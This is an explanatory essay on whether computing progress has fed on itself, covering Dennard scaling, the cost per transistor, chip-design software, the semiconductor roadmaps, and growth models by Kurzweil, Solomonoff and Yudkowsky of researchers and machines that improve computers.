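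This depends on lowering the voltage too. If engineers shrink the transistor by the same factor but don't lower the voltage, it switches twice as fast, but its power rises by 43 percent while its area halves. Heat per unit area then increases 2.9-fold in one generation and about 25-fold in three. This is why The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) calls the rule necessary for decades of Moore's law, though not sufficient. Transistor counts have kept rising since the rule broke down in the early 2000s, but chip makers have had to manage the heat in other ways.

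### From smaller to cheaper

Neither Moore's count of components nor Dennard's rule includes a price. Kenneth Flamm connects them to money with an identity, an equation that is true by definition:

cost per transistor = (processing cost per unit of wafer area × area per transistor) / share of chips that work.

It leaves out packaging and testing, which would have been a serious omission in 1965. Flamm notes that packaging was then the main cost, so early chips became cheaper per component largely because more components shared one package. By 1975, processing the silicon accounted for most of the cost.

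Suppose that a square centimetre of wafer costs $10 to process and holds a million transistors, and that 80 percent of the chips work. A million working transistors then cost $10/0.8, or $12.50. The table shows how this changes when the next generation doubles the density, first at the same wafer cost and then at a wafer cost 50 percent higher.

| | Old generation | New generation, same wafer cost | New generation, wafer cost up by half |
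|---|---|---|---|
| Processing cost per cm² | $10 | $10 | $15 |
| Area per million transistors | 1 cm² | 0.5 cm² | 0.5 cm² |
| Share of chips that work | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Cost per million transistors | $12.50 | $6.25 | $9.38 |
| Halving time at three years per generation | | 3.0 years | 7.2 years |

Density doubles every three years in both cases, so a chart of transistor counts would look the same, but in one of them the cost per transistor takes more than twice as long to halve. If the wafer cost doubled along with the density, transistors would not get cheaper. The cost also depends on the share of chips that work. If that share dropped from 80 to 60 percent while density doubled and wafer cost stayed constant, a million transistors would cost $8.33, a fall of a third instead of a half.

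For decades, the industry stayed close to the favourable case. Moore said the price of finished silicon had been about a billion dollars an acre, or roughly $25 per square centimetre, for as long as he had been in the business. Mack gives three reasons for this stability: wafers got larger, the share of working chips rose from around 20 percent in the 1970s to 80 or 90 percent, and lithography tools became 100 times as expensive over 35 years but also 100 times as fast.

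The cost per square centimetre of working silicon is only approximately constant. Flamm cites an estimate that the processing cost of each square centimetre, working or not, rose by 5.5 percent a year between 1983 and 1998. At that rate the cost more than doubled over the period, so the share of silicon that worked would also have had to more than double to offset it. With a new generation every three years, the cost per transistor falls by 21 percent a year if the working share rises enough to offset the increase fully, and by 16 percent if the share doesn't rise at all.

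Actual prices fell faster than either figure. Flamm's 2004 study finds that the prices of memory chips and microprocessors, adjusted for quality, fell by roughly 30 percent a year from 1974 to 1995. Part of the reason is that designers were still finding clever ways to save space. Each generation of DRAM held four times as many bits, which would have taken twice the area with finer lines alone. Designers needed only about 1.4 times the area, because they built memory cells in three dimensions and stacked more layers of wiring. Putting that figure into the identity gives a fall of 30 percent a year. The match is less impressive for memory chips than it looks, since Flamm took the factor of 1.4 from DRAM, but he calculated the price index without using it.

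### How much this explains without feedback

Together, Dennard's rule and the identity imply that a dollar buys 2.9 times as much switching with each generation, if a square centimetre of working silicon always costs the same and designers use every transistor. At three years per generation, computing per dollar doubles every 1.9 years, the same as Tegmark's average for the century. This calculation doesn't depend on anyone using a computer to design chips. Better computers may have helped, but the joint improvement in price, speed and energy use is no evidence that they did, because making a transistor smaller improves all three.

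The calculation does not account for the slow decade after 1975 in Nordhaus's record, the much faster one that followed, or the progress made before there were chips. It also assumes three years per generation. Dennard's rule gives the benefit of a 30 percent shrink, but engineers still had to find a way to print the smaller pattern, and the rule does not determine how long that took. Flamm argued in 2004 that no law of physics made Moore's law inevitable, and that the pace was steady before the 1990s because companies expected their competitors to keep to it. In his later study, he also calls the process self-reinforcing, because cheaper computers reduced the cost of modeling and engineering the next chips. If this feedback existed, it worked by shortening the time between generations or by helping designers pack components more tightly.

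Moore's papers contain little sign that computers were helping to improve chips before 1975. His 1965 article mentions design software once, as a new invention that could "perhaps" turn a logic diagram into a finished circuit without special engineering. Ten years later, he divided the growth among chip area, line width and cleverness without considering whether computers had contributed to any of them. They may have contributed to cleverness, which was the largest of the three and the only one he could not measure directly.

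## 1971 to 2016: computers that design chips and an industry that plans by the trend

When Moore broke down the sources of progress in 1975, he did not include computers, but within about ten years engineers could hardly design a leading processor without them. Design software is the most direct way computers may have helped produce better computers. Progress may also have led to more progress because cheap chips brought in money for research and new factories, and because companies planned on the assumption that the trend would continue.

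### From plastic film to software

People drew the 2,300 transistors of Intel's first microprocessor by hand and cut the pattern of each layer out of plastic film at hundreds of times its final size. Shape of Code's *Moore's law was a socially constructed project* points out that twice as many transistors required twice as many engineers, so their cost or the difficulty of coordinating them would eventually have stopped the doubling. Software took over the work in steps.

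Circuit simulation let engineers test a design without building it from separate parts. SPICE, a program that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in the early 1970s, divides time into tiny steps. For each step, it finds the voltages at which the current into every junction equals the current out. A transistor's current isn't proportional to its voltage, so the program starts with a guess and corrects it several times. Suppose a simulation covers 100 transistors and 1,000 time steps, with four rounds of correction per step and 50 arithmetic operations per transistor in each round. Nordhaus's clerk, at 16 seconds per operation, would need about 45 working years to do the resulting 20 million operations.

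Designers also had to know the long list of minimum widths and gaps specific to the factory that would make their chip. Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology and Lynn Conway of Xerox offered a short set of general rules in a 1980 textbook. They expressed each dimension as a multiple of a single length, λ. For example, a wire might have to be at least 2λ wide. If a new process halved λ, the same drawing gave a chip with a quarter of the area. The rules didn't require a computer, but they made layouts simple enough for a program to check, and designers could send the result to a distant factory as a file.

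Placement and wiring programs choose the position of each block of circuitry and the route of each wire. Even 20 blocks can fill 20 positions in 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, and a computer that tried a billion of them per second would need 77 years to try them all. The chip industry's joint plan, the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, 2003 Edition, Design* (ITRS, 2003), describes such problems as intractable. Design programs therefore use rules of thumb that give good answers instead of perfect ones. A faster computer can try more arrangements, so it is more likely to find a good one.

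Logic synthesis, which spread from the late 1980s, freed designers from drawing individual gates. They describe what data the chip should store and how the data should change at each tick of its clock, and a program finds a set of gates that does this. The program has to compare the size and speed of many equivalent circuits. Designers then run further simulations to check that the chip does what they intended. This checking became such a large task that by 2003, according to the ITRS, more engineers checked microprocessors than designed them.

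Computers also began to correct the masks, the plates through which manufacturers shine light to print a pattern on silicon. *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"* (Schaller, 1996), a student paper that draws on interviews with Moore and Mead, describes the industry's worry about printing features smaller than the wavelength of the light. A Bell Labs researcher compared it to painting a line narrower than the brush. The blurred light rounds off corners and shortens lines, so software predicts the blur and distorts the shapes on the mask to compensate. Nobody could do this by hand for millions of shapes. Through mask correction, computers help manufacturers make smaller transistors, in addition to helping designers use more of them through placement and synthesis programs.

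All these programs run on existing computers but must handle a chip larger than any before it. Suppose the new chip has twice as many transistors, and the same money now buys a computer twice as fast. If a program's work is proportional to the number of transistors, the program takes as long as before. But if the work grows as the number of transistors to the power of 1.5, each doubling makes the run 41 percent longer, and after five doublings it takes almost six times as long. So besides faster computers, designers needed better methods, such as dividing a chip into blocks and treating each finished block as a single part.

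### What better design methods saved

The roadmap contains estimates of how much all this helped. In 1990, a designer could complete about 4,000 logic gates (16,000 transistors) a year. ITRS puts the figure for 2003 at 125,000 gates, and the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, 2011 Edition, Design* (ITRS, 2011) puts it at 1.2 million from 2009.

Both editions calculate what a typical chip would have cost to design without these gains. The 2003 example is a 4.9-million-gate chip for a handheld computer. Designing it took about 39 designer-years, each costing roughly $500,000 in labour and software, for a total of $20 million. At 1990 productivity, it would have taken 1,225 designer-years and cost $630 million. Designing the hardware for a 48.9-million-gate chip in 2011 cost $25.7 million with the improvements and would have cost $7.7 billion without them. Software for the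 chip added another $14.1 million.

These savings restate the productivity gains. The cost without better methods is 31 times the actual cost in the first case and 300 times in the second because designers' output had risen by those factors. No company would have paid $7.7 billion to design a chip for a portable gadget, and both editions acknowledge that without better methods, chips would have done less.

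The productivity gains also include much more than software. The table groups the changes between 1990 and 2011 by type. The gains multiply, as Moore's factors do, so the last two columns convert them into doublings.

| Type of change | Years | Gain in output per designer | Doublings | Share of all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software and modelling | 1993, 2001, 2003, 2005 | 5-fold | 2.3 | 28% |
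| Reuse of finished blocks | 1997, 1999, 2007 | 18-fold | 4.2 | 51% |
| Chips with many identical processors | 2009 | 2-fold | 1.0 | 12% |
| Engineers able to do every step | 1995 | 1.6-fold | 0.7 | 9% |
| Total | | 300-fold | 8.2 | 100% |

Half of the progress came from reusing blocks of circuitry. Reuse is also self-reinforcing, because old designs become parts of new ones, but it depends more on a stock of finished designs than on fast computers. The share for software is probably too low, because software also made blocks easier to reuse. The estimates also begin in 1990, when designers already had circuit simulation, simplified layout rules and early synthesis programs, so they don't cover the switch from drawing by hand.

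The underlying data are shaky. The 2003 edition reports productivity growth of 39.6 percent a year, but the figures in its table imply about 30 percent. A Japanese working group's estimate for 1999 was six times as high as the roadmap's, or twelve times with reuse. ITRS suggested in 2003 that the two estimates came from different parts of the market. Design & Reuse's *DAC 2011* (2011) reports complaints at a conference that the roadmap's well-known cost chart relied on one company's figures for a single design. The roadmap's design group was also arguing for more investment in design tools, so it had a reason to stress their value.

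Even on these figures, designers' output did not quite keep up with what factories could make. Our World in Data's figures give a doubling time of 2.03 years, which means the highest transistor count on a microprocessor rose about 1,300-fold between 1990 and 2011. Output per designer rose 300-fold, so a chip that matched the record would have needed about four times as many designer-years in 2011 as in 1990. The roadmap calls this shortfall the design productivity gap. Larger teams therefore did some of the extra design work, as in the invented industry that halved its costs by hiring.

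Shape of Code makes a stronger claim, that without design software chips would have stopped growing in the early 1980s at around 150,000 transistors. It gives no calculation for this limit. At the 1990 rate, designing 150,000 transistors would take fewer than ten designer-years, though drawing by hand was slower. Memory chips could also have grown well beyond the limit because they repeat the same cell. More important for the cost of computing, the blog also argues that transistors would have kept shrinking, because smaller transistors let a manufacturer fit more chips of the same design on a wafer, which lowers the cost of each chip. In that case, Moore's law would have failed for processors while transistors continued to get cheaper.

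### Sales that pay for the next factory

Chip makers needed growing sales to pay for research and equipment. Lower prices attracted new buyers, whose money paid for the next generation of chips, which were cheaper still. This works only if the number of transistors sold grows faster than their price falls. If the price of a transistor halves every two years, customers must buy twice as many over the same period to keep the industry's income constant.

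Income also had to cover increasingly expensive factories. Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. The historical figures are only roughly consistent with it. Schaller reports that the cost rose from $14 million in 1966 to $1.5 billion in 1995, after adjusting for inflation, which is a doubling every 4.3 years. Kyu's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps* repeats the four-year rule and gives a cost of $14 billion for 2015. But the rise from $1.5 billion in 1995 to $14 billion in 2015 is a doubling every 6.2 years, even without adjusting for inflation. At four years per doubling, a factory would have cost $48 billion by 2015.

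If factory costs double every four years and the price of a transistor halves every two, the industry has to sell 68 percent more transistors each year to keep factory costs at a constant share of its income. Personal computers supplied much of this growth. In the mid-1990s, computers accounted for 60 percent of demand for chips, and telephones, the next largest use, for 10 percent. New software gave people a reason to replace computers that still worked. Microsoft's Basic, a programming product, grew from 4,000 lines of code in 1975 to about half a million twenty years later, doubling every 2.9 years. Its word processor, Word, doubled about every two years. These figures, which Schaller reports from a study by Nathan Myhrvold of Microsoft, do not support Myhrvold's claim that the company's programs had grown even faster than Moore's law.

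Companies also kept costs down by sharing factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese company founded in 1987, made chips that other firms had designed. According to Kyu, its technology started two generations behind the best but caught up within ten years. Its customers could sell advanced chips without building a factory, and TSMC could keep its production lines busy even when one customer's product failed. As factory costs rose, fewer companies could afford to build one, long before those costs stopped progress.

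In 1995 Dan Hutcheson, who headed the market research firm VLSI Research, predicted that the price per transistor would reach its lowest point between 2003 and 2005, after which there would be no economic reason to shrink transistors. Intel introduced several generations of smaller transistors in the ten years after 2005.

This cycle doesn't depend on computers helping to design chips. It would work just as well if every chip went into a radio, provided that lower prices brought in enough new buyers. The experience curve implies that making more chips also taught companies to make them more cheaply, but whether it did is a separate question.

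### From forecast to timetable

Moore later said he didn't think anybody was planning their business around his 1975 forecast. By the 1990s, the whole industry was doing so. The change began when American companies came to fear Japanese chip makers, which overtook them in market share in the mid-1980s. According to Kyu, the US Semiconductor Industry Association had already set up joint university research in 1982, because companies could no longer afford to duplicate one another's work. In 1992 it organized the first national roadmap for chip technology. A fuller edition followed in 1994, with continued progress according to Moore's law as a "central assumption".

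In 1998 the association invited Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to help produce an international roadmap. The roadmap continued until 2016, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law announced from Silicon Valley* (2026), though Kyu says it ended in 2015, the year of the last edition. A successor with a broader agenda published its first report in 2017.

Each full edition covered the next 15 years. The early ones assumed that manufacturers would quadruple the number of bits on a DRAM chip every three years, then listed what this required of printing, materials, testing and packaging. White cells in the tables marked requirements that manufacturers could already meet, yellow cells marked those with a known solution, and red cells marked those that nobody knew how to meet. A row of red cells became known as a red brick wall. Researchers could use the tables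 to see years in advance where they needed a breakthrough.

The roadmap gave suppliers common dates to work towards. A new printing machine is of little use without suitable masks and light-sensitive coatings, and no supplier wants to finish its part years before the others. But the dates were not binding, and companies beat many of them. The table compares the 1994 schedule with the dates Kyu gives for Intel's processors.

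| Smallest feature size in the 1994 roadmap | Scheduled year | Year Intel reached it or a slightly smaller size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 micrometres | 1995 | 1995 |
| 0.25 micrometres | 1998 | 1998 |
| 0.18 micrometres | 2001 | 1999 |
| 0.13 micrometres | 2004 | 2001 |
| 0.10 micrometres | 2007 | 2004 |
| 0.07 micrometres | 2010 | 2006 |

The comparison is imperfect because the roadmap's dates refer to the first DRAM chips of each generation, and because the names of generations gradually stopped matching any measured feature. Still, a four-year lead over the roadmap by 2006 is hard to explain if companies were simply carrying out a shared plan. A published target may have encouraged them to move faster, since a firm that only met it could expect a competitor to get there first.

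The roadmap's targets also changed as it became clear what engineers could do. The 2001 edition forecast that a DRAM cell would take up 0.0041 square micrometres in 2013. The target rose to 0.0061 in 2003, fell to 0.0031 in 2011, and rose to 0.0047 in the 2013 edition. The first target was within 15 percent of the last, which is impressive for a forecast made 12 years in advance. But the revisions in between suggest that the roadmap often followed the technology instead of leading it.

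### Prophecy or management tool

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that a technological trend can persist partly because people believe it will. Companies that expect chips to improve on schedule invest in the research needed to keep up, and their investment makes the expectation come true. In an interview that Schaller quotes, Moore said everyone in the industry knew that a company would fall behind if it didn't stay close to the curve, "so it sort of drives itself". Mead, whose calculations in the early 1970s had shown that transistors could keep shrinking, said that Moore's forecast gave engineers permission to believe in further progress.

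Ethan Mollick gave a more specific account in 2006. Before the late 1970s, a technical setback at a few American companies could delay a whole generation of chips. Then the Japanese government and five electronics firms ran a joint research programme, and their 64-kilobit memory chips reached the market almost two years before most American ones. The cost of a memory chip fell quickly as output rose, so the first companies to sell a new generation could undercut later ones. But moving too fast was also risky, and most of the American firms were late because they had tried to introduce techniques intended for the following generation. Companies therefore had good reason to stay close to the trend, and Mollick found that the density of memory chips doubled about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s.

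In Mollick's account, firms kept to the pace of Moore's law mainly because they risked losing customers to competitors if they fell behind. Even a company that had never heard of the law would have lost its market by arriving two years late. Belief in the law can help to explain how firms settled on the same pace.

In *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Christophe Lécuyer gives Moore and Intel a much more active role, arguing that Moore designed the law as a tool for driving innovation, selling chips and beating competitors. Intel could stay on schedule only if other companies developed the necessary materials and equipment in time, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry and set up the roadmaps. Lécuyer concludes that this helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

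This fits the period of the roadmaps better than the law's early years, since Moore did not think anyone relied on his forecast when he revised it in 1975. Lécuyer's account is also compatible with Mollick's, because Intel could promote a schedule that competition then enforced. The two accounts differ mainly on whether the common pace emerged from rivalry or from one company's strategy. Both could be true, with Japanese competition mattering more around 1980 and Intel's influence on suppliers mattering more in the 1990s.

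None of these accounts can explain the rapid fall in costs before Moore's forecast, and belief can't overcome every technical obstacle. The red brick wall for DRAM cells was 12 years away in the 2001 roadmap but, according to Kyu, only four years away in its 2017 successor, even though the industry had been planning around the trend for a quarter of a century.

### Necessary tools and the pace of progress

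Of the mechanisms described here, only design and manufacturing software is strictly a feedback from computing power to computing progress. Sales can pay for research and competition can hold companies to a schedule even if no one uses a computer to design chips. This matters when forecasting how faster computers or more capable software would affect the trend, because neither would directly speed up factory construction or the testing of new materials.

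The software was clearly necessary, but a necessary tool does not always determine how fast the work goes. Suppose that a new generation of chips takes 36 months to develop, and that engineers spend six of those months waiting for computers to finish calculations that nobody could do by hand. The chips could not be developed without computers, but computers twice as fast would shorten the work by only three months, or 8 percent, and even infinitely fast ones would save only six months, or 17 percent.

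Several facts suggest that design software was not the main limit on how fast transistors shrank. The design productivity gap means that factories were supplying transistors faster than designers could make good use of them. The roadmap also based its pace on DRAM, which needs less design work than a processor. Both editions of ITRS say that the industry invested far more in manufacturing technology than in design technology.

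Design software may still have determined how quickly processors improved. Manufacturing a chip took weeks, while designing and checking it took months or years, so better programs could bring a new processor to market sooner or let designers do more with the same number of transistors. Computers also helped shrink transistors by correcting masks and simulating the manufacturing process, although the roadmap's estimates of design productivity don't include this.

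The size of the feedback is therefore uncertain. Schaller considered the idea that expectations sustain the trend "far from being validated or disproved", and Kyu says researchers have not studied the effect of the roadmaps well. For design software, the roadmap compares 1990 with later years, but the programs, the stock of reusable blocks, the engineers' skills and the speed of the computers all changed over that time, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of them. A direct test would compare similar design teams with faster and slower computers, and measure how much sooner the teams with faster computers finished or how much better their chips were.

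## 1985 to 2013: the mathematics of technology that improves itself

Between 1985 and 2013, Ray Solomonoff, Ray Kurzweil and Eliezer Yudkowsky each used equations to work out how fast computing would improve if computers, or minds running on them, did the work of improving it. Depending on the strength of this feedback, such equations can give progress that slows down, doubles steadily for ever, or reaches infinite computing power within a few years.

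### Kurzweil's equations

Kurzweil gives the mathematics behind his law of accelerating returns in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He writes *V* for the calculations per second that a fixed sum buys, and *W* for the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

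*V* = *c*₁*W* and d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*.

Putting the first equation into the second gives d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*. This is the equation for Tegmark's embryo, and its solution is *W* = *W*₀e^(*c*₁*c*₂*t*). Computing power doubles every 0.693/(*c*₁*c*₂) years, so a doubling time of two years requires *c*₁*c*₂ to be 0.35.

Kurzweil considers it conservative to make *V* proportional to *W*, because inventions tend to multiply one another's effects. Four independent inventions that each double a computer's speed make it 16 times as fast, but his equation only adds their contributions. His assumption about how knowledge grows is much less conservative, because it implies that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge, however much people already know, and that engineers without computers would learn nothing.

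Steady doubling was also too slow for Kurzweil's reading of the record. Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, says that price-performance took three years to double at the start of the twentieth century, two years around 1950 and about one year by 2004. He explains the acceleration by growing resources, since people invest more in improving computers as computers become more useful. In the appendix, he lets these resources, *N*, grow exponentially and makes the growth of knowledge proportional to them as well:

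*N* = *c*₃e^(*c*₄*t*) and d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*NV* = *c*₁*c*₂*c*₃e^(*c*₄*t*)*W*.

The growth rate of *W* is now *c*₁*c*₂*c*₃e^(*c*₄*t*), which itself rises exponentially. Adding up that rate from time zero gives

*W* = *W*₀ exp[(*c*₁*c*₂*c*₃/*c*₄)(e^(*c*₄*t*) − 1)],

where exp[*x*] is another way of writing e^*x*. Mathematicians call this a double exponential. The doubling time halves every 0.693/*c*₄ years but never reaches zero, so knowledge is finite at every date.

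Kurzweil fitted a curve of this type to the machines of the twentieth century. The calculations per second that $1,000 buys are

*S* = 10^[6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11].

On this curve, the doubling time is 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000. The early part of the curve is based on the disputed data from before 1940.

The curve also fits badly with Kurzweil's explanation. Its growth rate rises 3.4-fold over the century. If growing resources caused this in the way his equation describes, they also grew only 3.4-fold, or 1.2 percent a year. Kurzweil estimates that the resources for computing had reached about a trillion dollars a year by 2005, which would imply about 300 billion a year in 1900. An industry that had made only a few thousand calculators by then can't have spent anything close to that. Resources must have grown far more than 3.4-fold, which suggests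 that each dollar bought less and less progress, an effect his equation leaves out.

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, questions the treatment of resources for another reason. Kurzweil argues that better computers attract more resources, but in his equation resources depend only on the date. If they grew in proportion to knowledge (*W*) instead, d*W*/d*t* would be proportional to *W*², and knowledge would become infinite at a finite date.

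### Slowing, steady and explosive growth

All these possibilities except the double exponential are cases of one equation,

d*W*/d*t* = *kW*^*a*.

The constant *k* sets the initial pace, and the exponent *a* measures how much existing knowledge speeds up the production of new knowledge. When knowledge doubles, the next doubling requires twice as large an addition, but new knowledge arrives 2^*a* times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2/2^*a*, or 2^(1−*a*), times as long as the one before. Doublings take longer and longer if *a* is below 1, and less and less time if it is above 1.

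In each case in the table, *W* starts at 1 and reaches 2 after two years, so *k* is 0.41, 0.35 and 0.25 respectively.

| Value of *W* | Years to reach it if *a* = 0.5 | If *a* = 1 | If *a* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 8.8 | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 14.5 | 8.0 | 3.75 |
| 32 | 22.5 | 10.0 | 3.875 |
| Infinity | Never | Never | 4.0 |

When *a* is 0.5, knowledge grows without limit, but each doubling takes 41 percent longer than the last. When *a* is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and infinitely many occur within four years. The solution is then *W* = 1/(1 − *t*/4), which is undefined at *t* = 4.

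Any exponent above 1 eventually makes knowledge infinite. If *a* is 1.1, each doubling takes 93 percent as long as the last, and knowledge becomes infinite after about 30 years. But the first five doublings take 8.7 years, compared with 10 years for *a* = 1. To tell the two cases apart, a forecaster would need accurate data over many doublings, and even then other causes could have changed the pace.

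Kurzweil rejects exponents above 1 because he finds it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world with finite matter and energy. He prefers d*W*/d*t* = *W* + *W* ln *W*. The logarithm comes from the argument that when the number of people on the Internet doubles, its value to each user rises but less than doubles. Starting from *W* = 1, this equation gives *W* = exp[e^*t* − 1], another double exponential. Sandberg shows that squaring the logarithm changes the solution to *W* = exp[tan *t*], which becomes infinite at *t* = 1.57. At *t* = 1 the two solutions are still close, at 5.6 for Kurzweil's equation and 4.7 for the squared version. An analogy with the Internet can't show which equation describes knowledge of how to build computers.

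An equation need not be discarded just because it gives an infinite result. Sandberg compares such results with the infinities in the theory of gravity, which show that a theory has reached the limit of its use. He thinks a growth model should be judged mainly on how well it fits the past and present. However, a good fit to the past can still mislead. For example, several researchers found that world population had followed a curve that would reach infinity at a finite date, but the population has not fitted that curve since 1970.

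### Kurzweil's five paradigms

Kurzweil's equations contain no limit to improvement, although every known way of building computers has one. A common model for growth towards a limit *K* is the logistic equation, d*X*/d*t* = *r*(*K* − *X*)*X*. It produces an S-curve, which rises almost exponentially at first and then levels off. The percentage growth rate falls to half its initial value when *X* reaches half of *K*, and to a tenth when *X* reaches 90 percent of *K*.

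Kurzweil argues that a new technology takes over whenever an old one levels off, so that a series of S-curves adds up to continued exponential growth. He calls these technologies paradigms and counts five: electromechanical calculators, relay machines, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, the only one Moore's law describes. His main example is the vacuum tube, which engineers kept shrinking through the 1950s until they could no longer maintain the vacuum in a smaller one. By then, transistors already had a strong niche market in portable radios. In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he says that at least twenty technologies are candidates to replace flat chips. He says people can't necessarily tell which will prevail, but he expects three-dimensional circuits.

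The objection to this argument is that Kurzweil chose the boundaries after seeing the results. He counts relay machines separately from electromechanical ones, although relays are electromechanical too and tubes replaced them within a few years. He counts the integrated circuit as one paradigm, from Moore's chips with 50 components to processors with billions of transistors. With such flexible boundaries, one can call any slowdown the end of a paradigm and any recovery the start of another. The recorded pace of progress also doesn't fit these boundaries especially well. In Nordhaus's data, the slowest post-war decade was 1975–85, in the middle of the integrated-circuit era, and progress then sped up without a change of paradigm.

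The choice of data points raises a similar problem. Sandberg warns that people can unknowingly pick points that suit their expectations, and that recent events look more important because people know more about them. His example comes from a broader version of Kurzweil's argument, which covers the whole history of life and technology. Theodore Modis collected major turning points from several sources and concluded that the growth of complexity was about halfway up a single S-curve. Kurzweil plotted the same data and concluded that the rate of paradigm shifts was doubling every decade.

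In an essay he reprinted in *celebrating* (2020), Kurzweil replies that his models are valid for theoretical reasons and also match the data. His theory is that when a technology matures, pressure for a replacement builds and research money flows to the candidates. This is a reason to expect a search for successors wherever he draws the boundaries between paradigms. It does not guarantee that the search will succeed in time, or that the successor will improve as fast. Five paradigms provide only four successful replacements, and the fall in memory and storage prices has slowed without a new technology restoring the old rate. The fall in computing costs since 1945 is well documented however one divides it into paradigms, so the objection matters mainly for the claim that another paradigm will continue it.

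### Solomonoff's artificial researchers

Kurzweil's equations have no separate term for researchers. Twenty years earlier, *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) had presented a model built around researchers. Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of machine learning, asked what would happen once machines could do the work of computer scientists.

He writes *c* for the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with the human community as 1. *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1. *R* is yearly spending on artificial researchers. If *R* is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as all the human computer scientists have. His two assumptions are

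d*c*/d*t* = *Rx* and d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*.

The community grows by the capacity the money buys, and computing power per dollar grows at a rate proportional to the community's size. Solomonoff assumed that human researchers alone would halve the cost of computing every four years, so *A* is 0.693/4, or 0.173. That rate was close to the one Nordhaus found for 1975–85.

The second assumption means that d*x*/d*t* = *Acx*. By the first, *x* equals (d*c*/d*t*)/*R*, so d*x*/d*t* = (*A*/*R*)*c* × d*c*/d*t*. Adding this up from the start, when *c* and *x* are both 1, gives *x* = 1 + *A*(*c*² − 1)/(2*R*), and therefore

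d*c*/d*t* = *R* + *A*(*c*² − 1)/2.

Once the community is large, the *c*² term dominates, and growth is explosive, as in the case *a* = 2. The community becomes infinite after about 4.5 years if *R* is 1, after 11 years if it is 0.1, and after 21.4 years if it is 0.01. (Solomonoff's own figures are about a tenth of a year longer.) Cutting spending a hundredfold lengthens the wait less than fivefold, because computing gets cheaper in the meantime.

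Solomonoff thought 0.1 was a reasonable value for *R*. The table shows how the model develops in that case.

| Size of the community | Years since the start | Time to halve the cost of computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 years |
| 2 | 5.3 | 2 years |
| 10 | 9.8 | 5 months |
| 100 | 10.9 | 2 weeks |

He didn't take the end point literally. "Infinity is a bit high", he wrote, and he warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. But he thought the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. In the model, nearly all of that growth comes in the last 14 months or so, and by the end the cost of computing halves every two weeks. Making a chip takes weeks even after the design is finished, so the equations probably fail before the community has grown a hundredfold.

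The most important assumption is that *A* stays constant, so that ten times as many researchers always improve computers ten times as fast. In the hypothetical industry that kept its pace only by hiring more researchers, *A* would have fallen 33-fold in half a century. Solomonoff suggested in an afterthought that a machine with *n* times the capacity might instead do far more than *n* times the research, because its parts can share information much more fully than separate people can. He had no data on the productivity of artificial researchers, since none existed.

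### Researchers who run on their own chips

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reached a similar result from a simpler thought experiment. Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, wanted a better analysis of an idea from the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design an even better machine, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion".

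Suppose that human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months. Now let the researchers themselves run on those computers, so that they think twice as fast after each doubling. They still need 18 months of thinking for the next doubling, but only nine months pass in the outside world. The one after that takes 4.5 months, and the total is

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months.

Each term is half the previous one, so infinitely many doublings fit into three years. If the researchers sped up continuously, without waiting for each doubling to finish, the doublings would fit into 26 months. Hans Moravec had used the same equation in the 1990s for computers that improve themselves. Yudkowsky calls the calculation naive and uses it to argue against the equally naive view that computers would keep doubling every 18 months no matter who did the research. He doesn't offer it as a forecast.

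Kurzweil seemed to hold that view when Yudkowsky questioned him in 2001. Yudkowsky asked why his chart showed the same trend continuing after computers had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered that machine superintelligence would keep the trend going. The old pace would continue only if chips became harder to improve at the same rate as the machines became better at improving them, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect such a coincidence. A mind running a million times as fast as a human one would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, so it would be strange if such minds still needed 18 months to develop the next generation of chips.

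The calculation leaves out rising difficulty, which is easy to add. If each doubling takes *m* times as much work as the last, and the researchers do it twice as fast, it takes *m*/2 times as long. The total time is

18 × [1 + *m*/2 + (*m*/2)² + …] months.

This adds up to a finite number, 18/(1 − *m*/2), only if *m* is below 2. In the general equation, *a* = 2 − log₂ *m*.

| Work per doubling, compared with the last (*m*) | First four doublings, in months | Total time for infinitely many doublings | Equivalent value of *a* |
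|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.3 | 3 years | 2 |
| 1.5 | 18, 13.5, 10.1, 7.6 | 6 years | 1.4 |
| 1.9 | 18, 17.1, 16.2, 15.4 | 30 years | 1.07 |
| 2 | 18, 18, 18, 18 | Infinite | 1 |
| 2.5 | 18, 22.5, 28.1, 35.2 | Infinite | 0.7 |

Yudkowsky argues that any regular rise in difficulty steep enough to prevent an explosion would contradict the history of computing. With *m* at 2 or more, human engineers working at a constant speed would have needed at least 36 months for the second doubling and 72 for the third. This assumes that research effort was constant, and an industry that doubled its effort with each doubling of computing power could have kept a steady pace even with *m* at 2.

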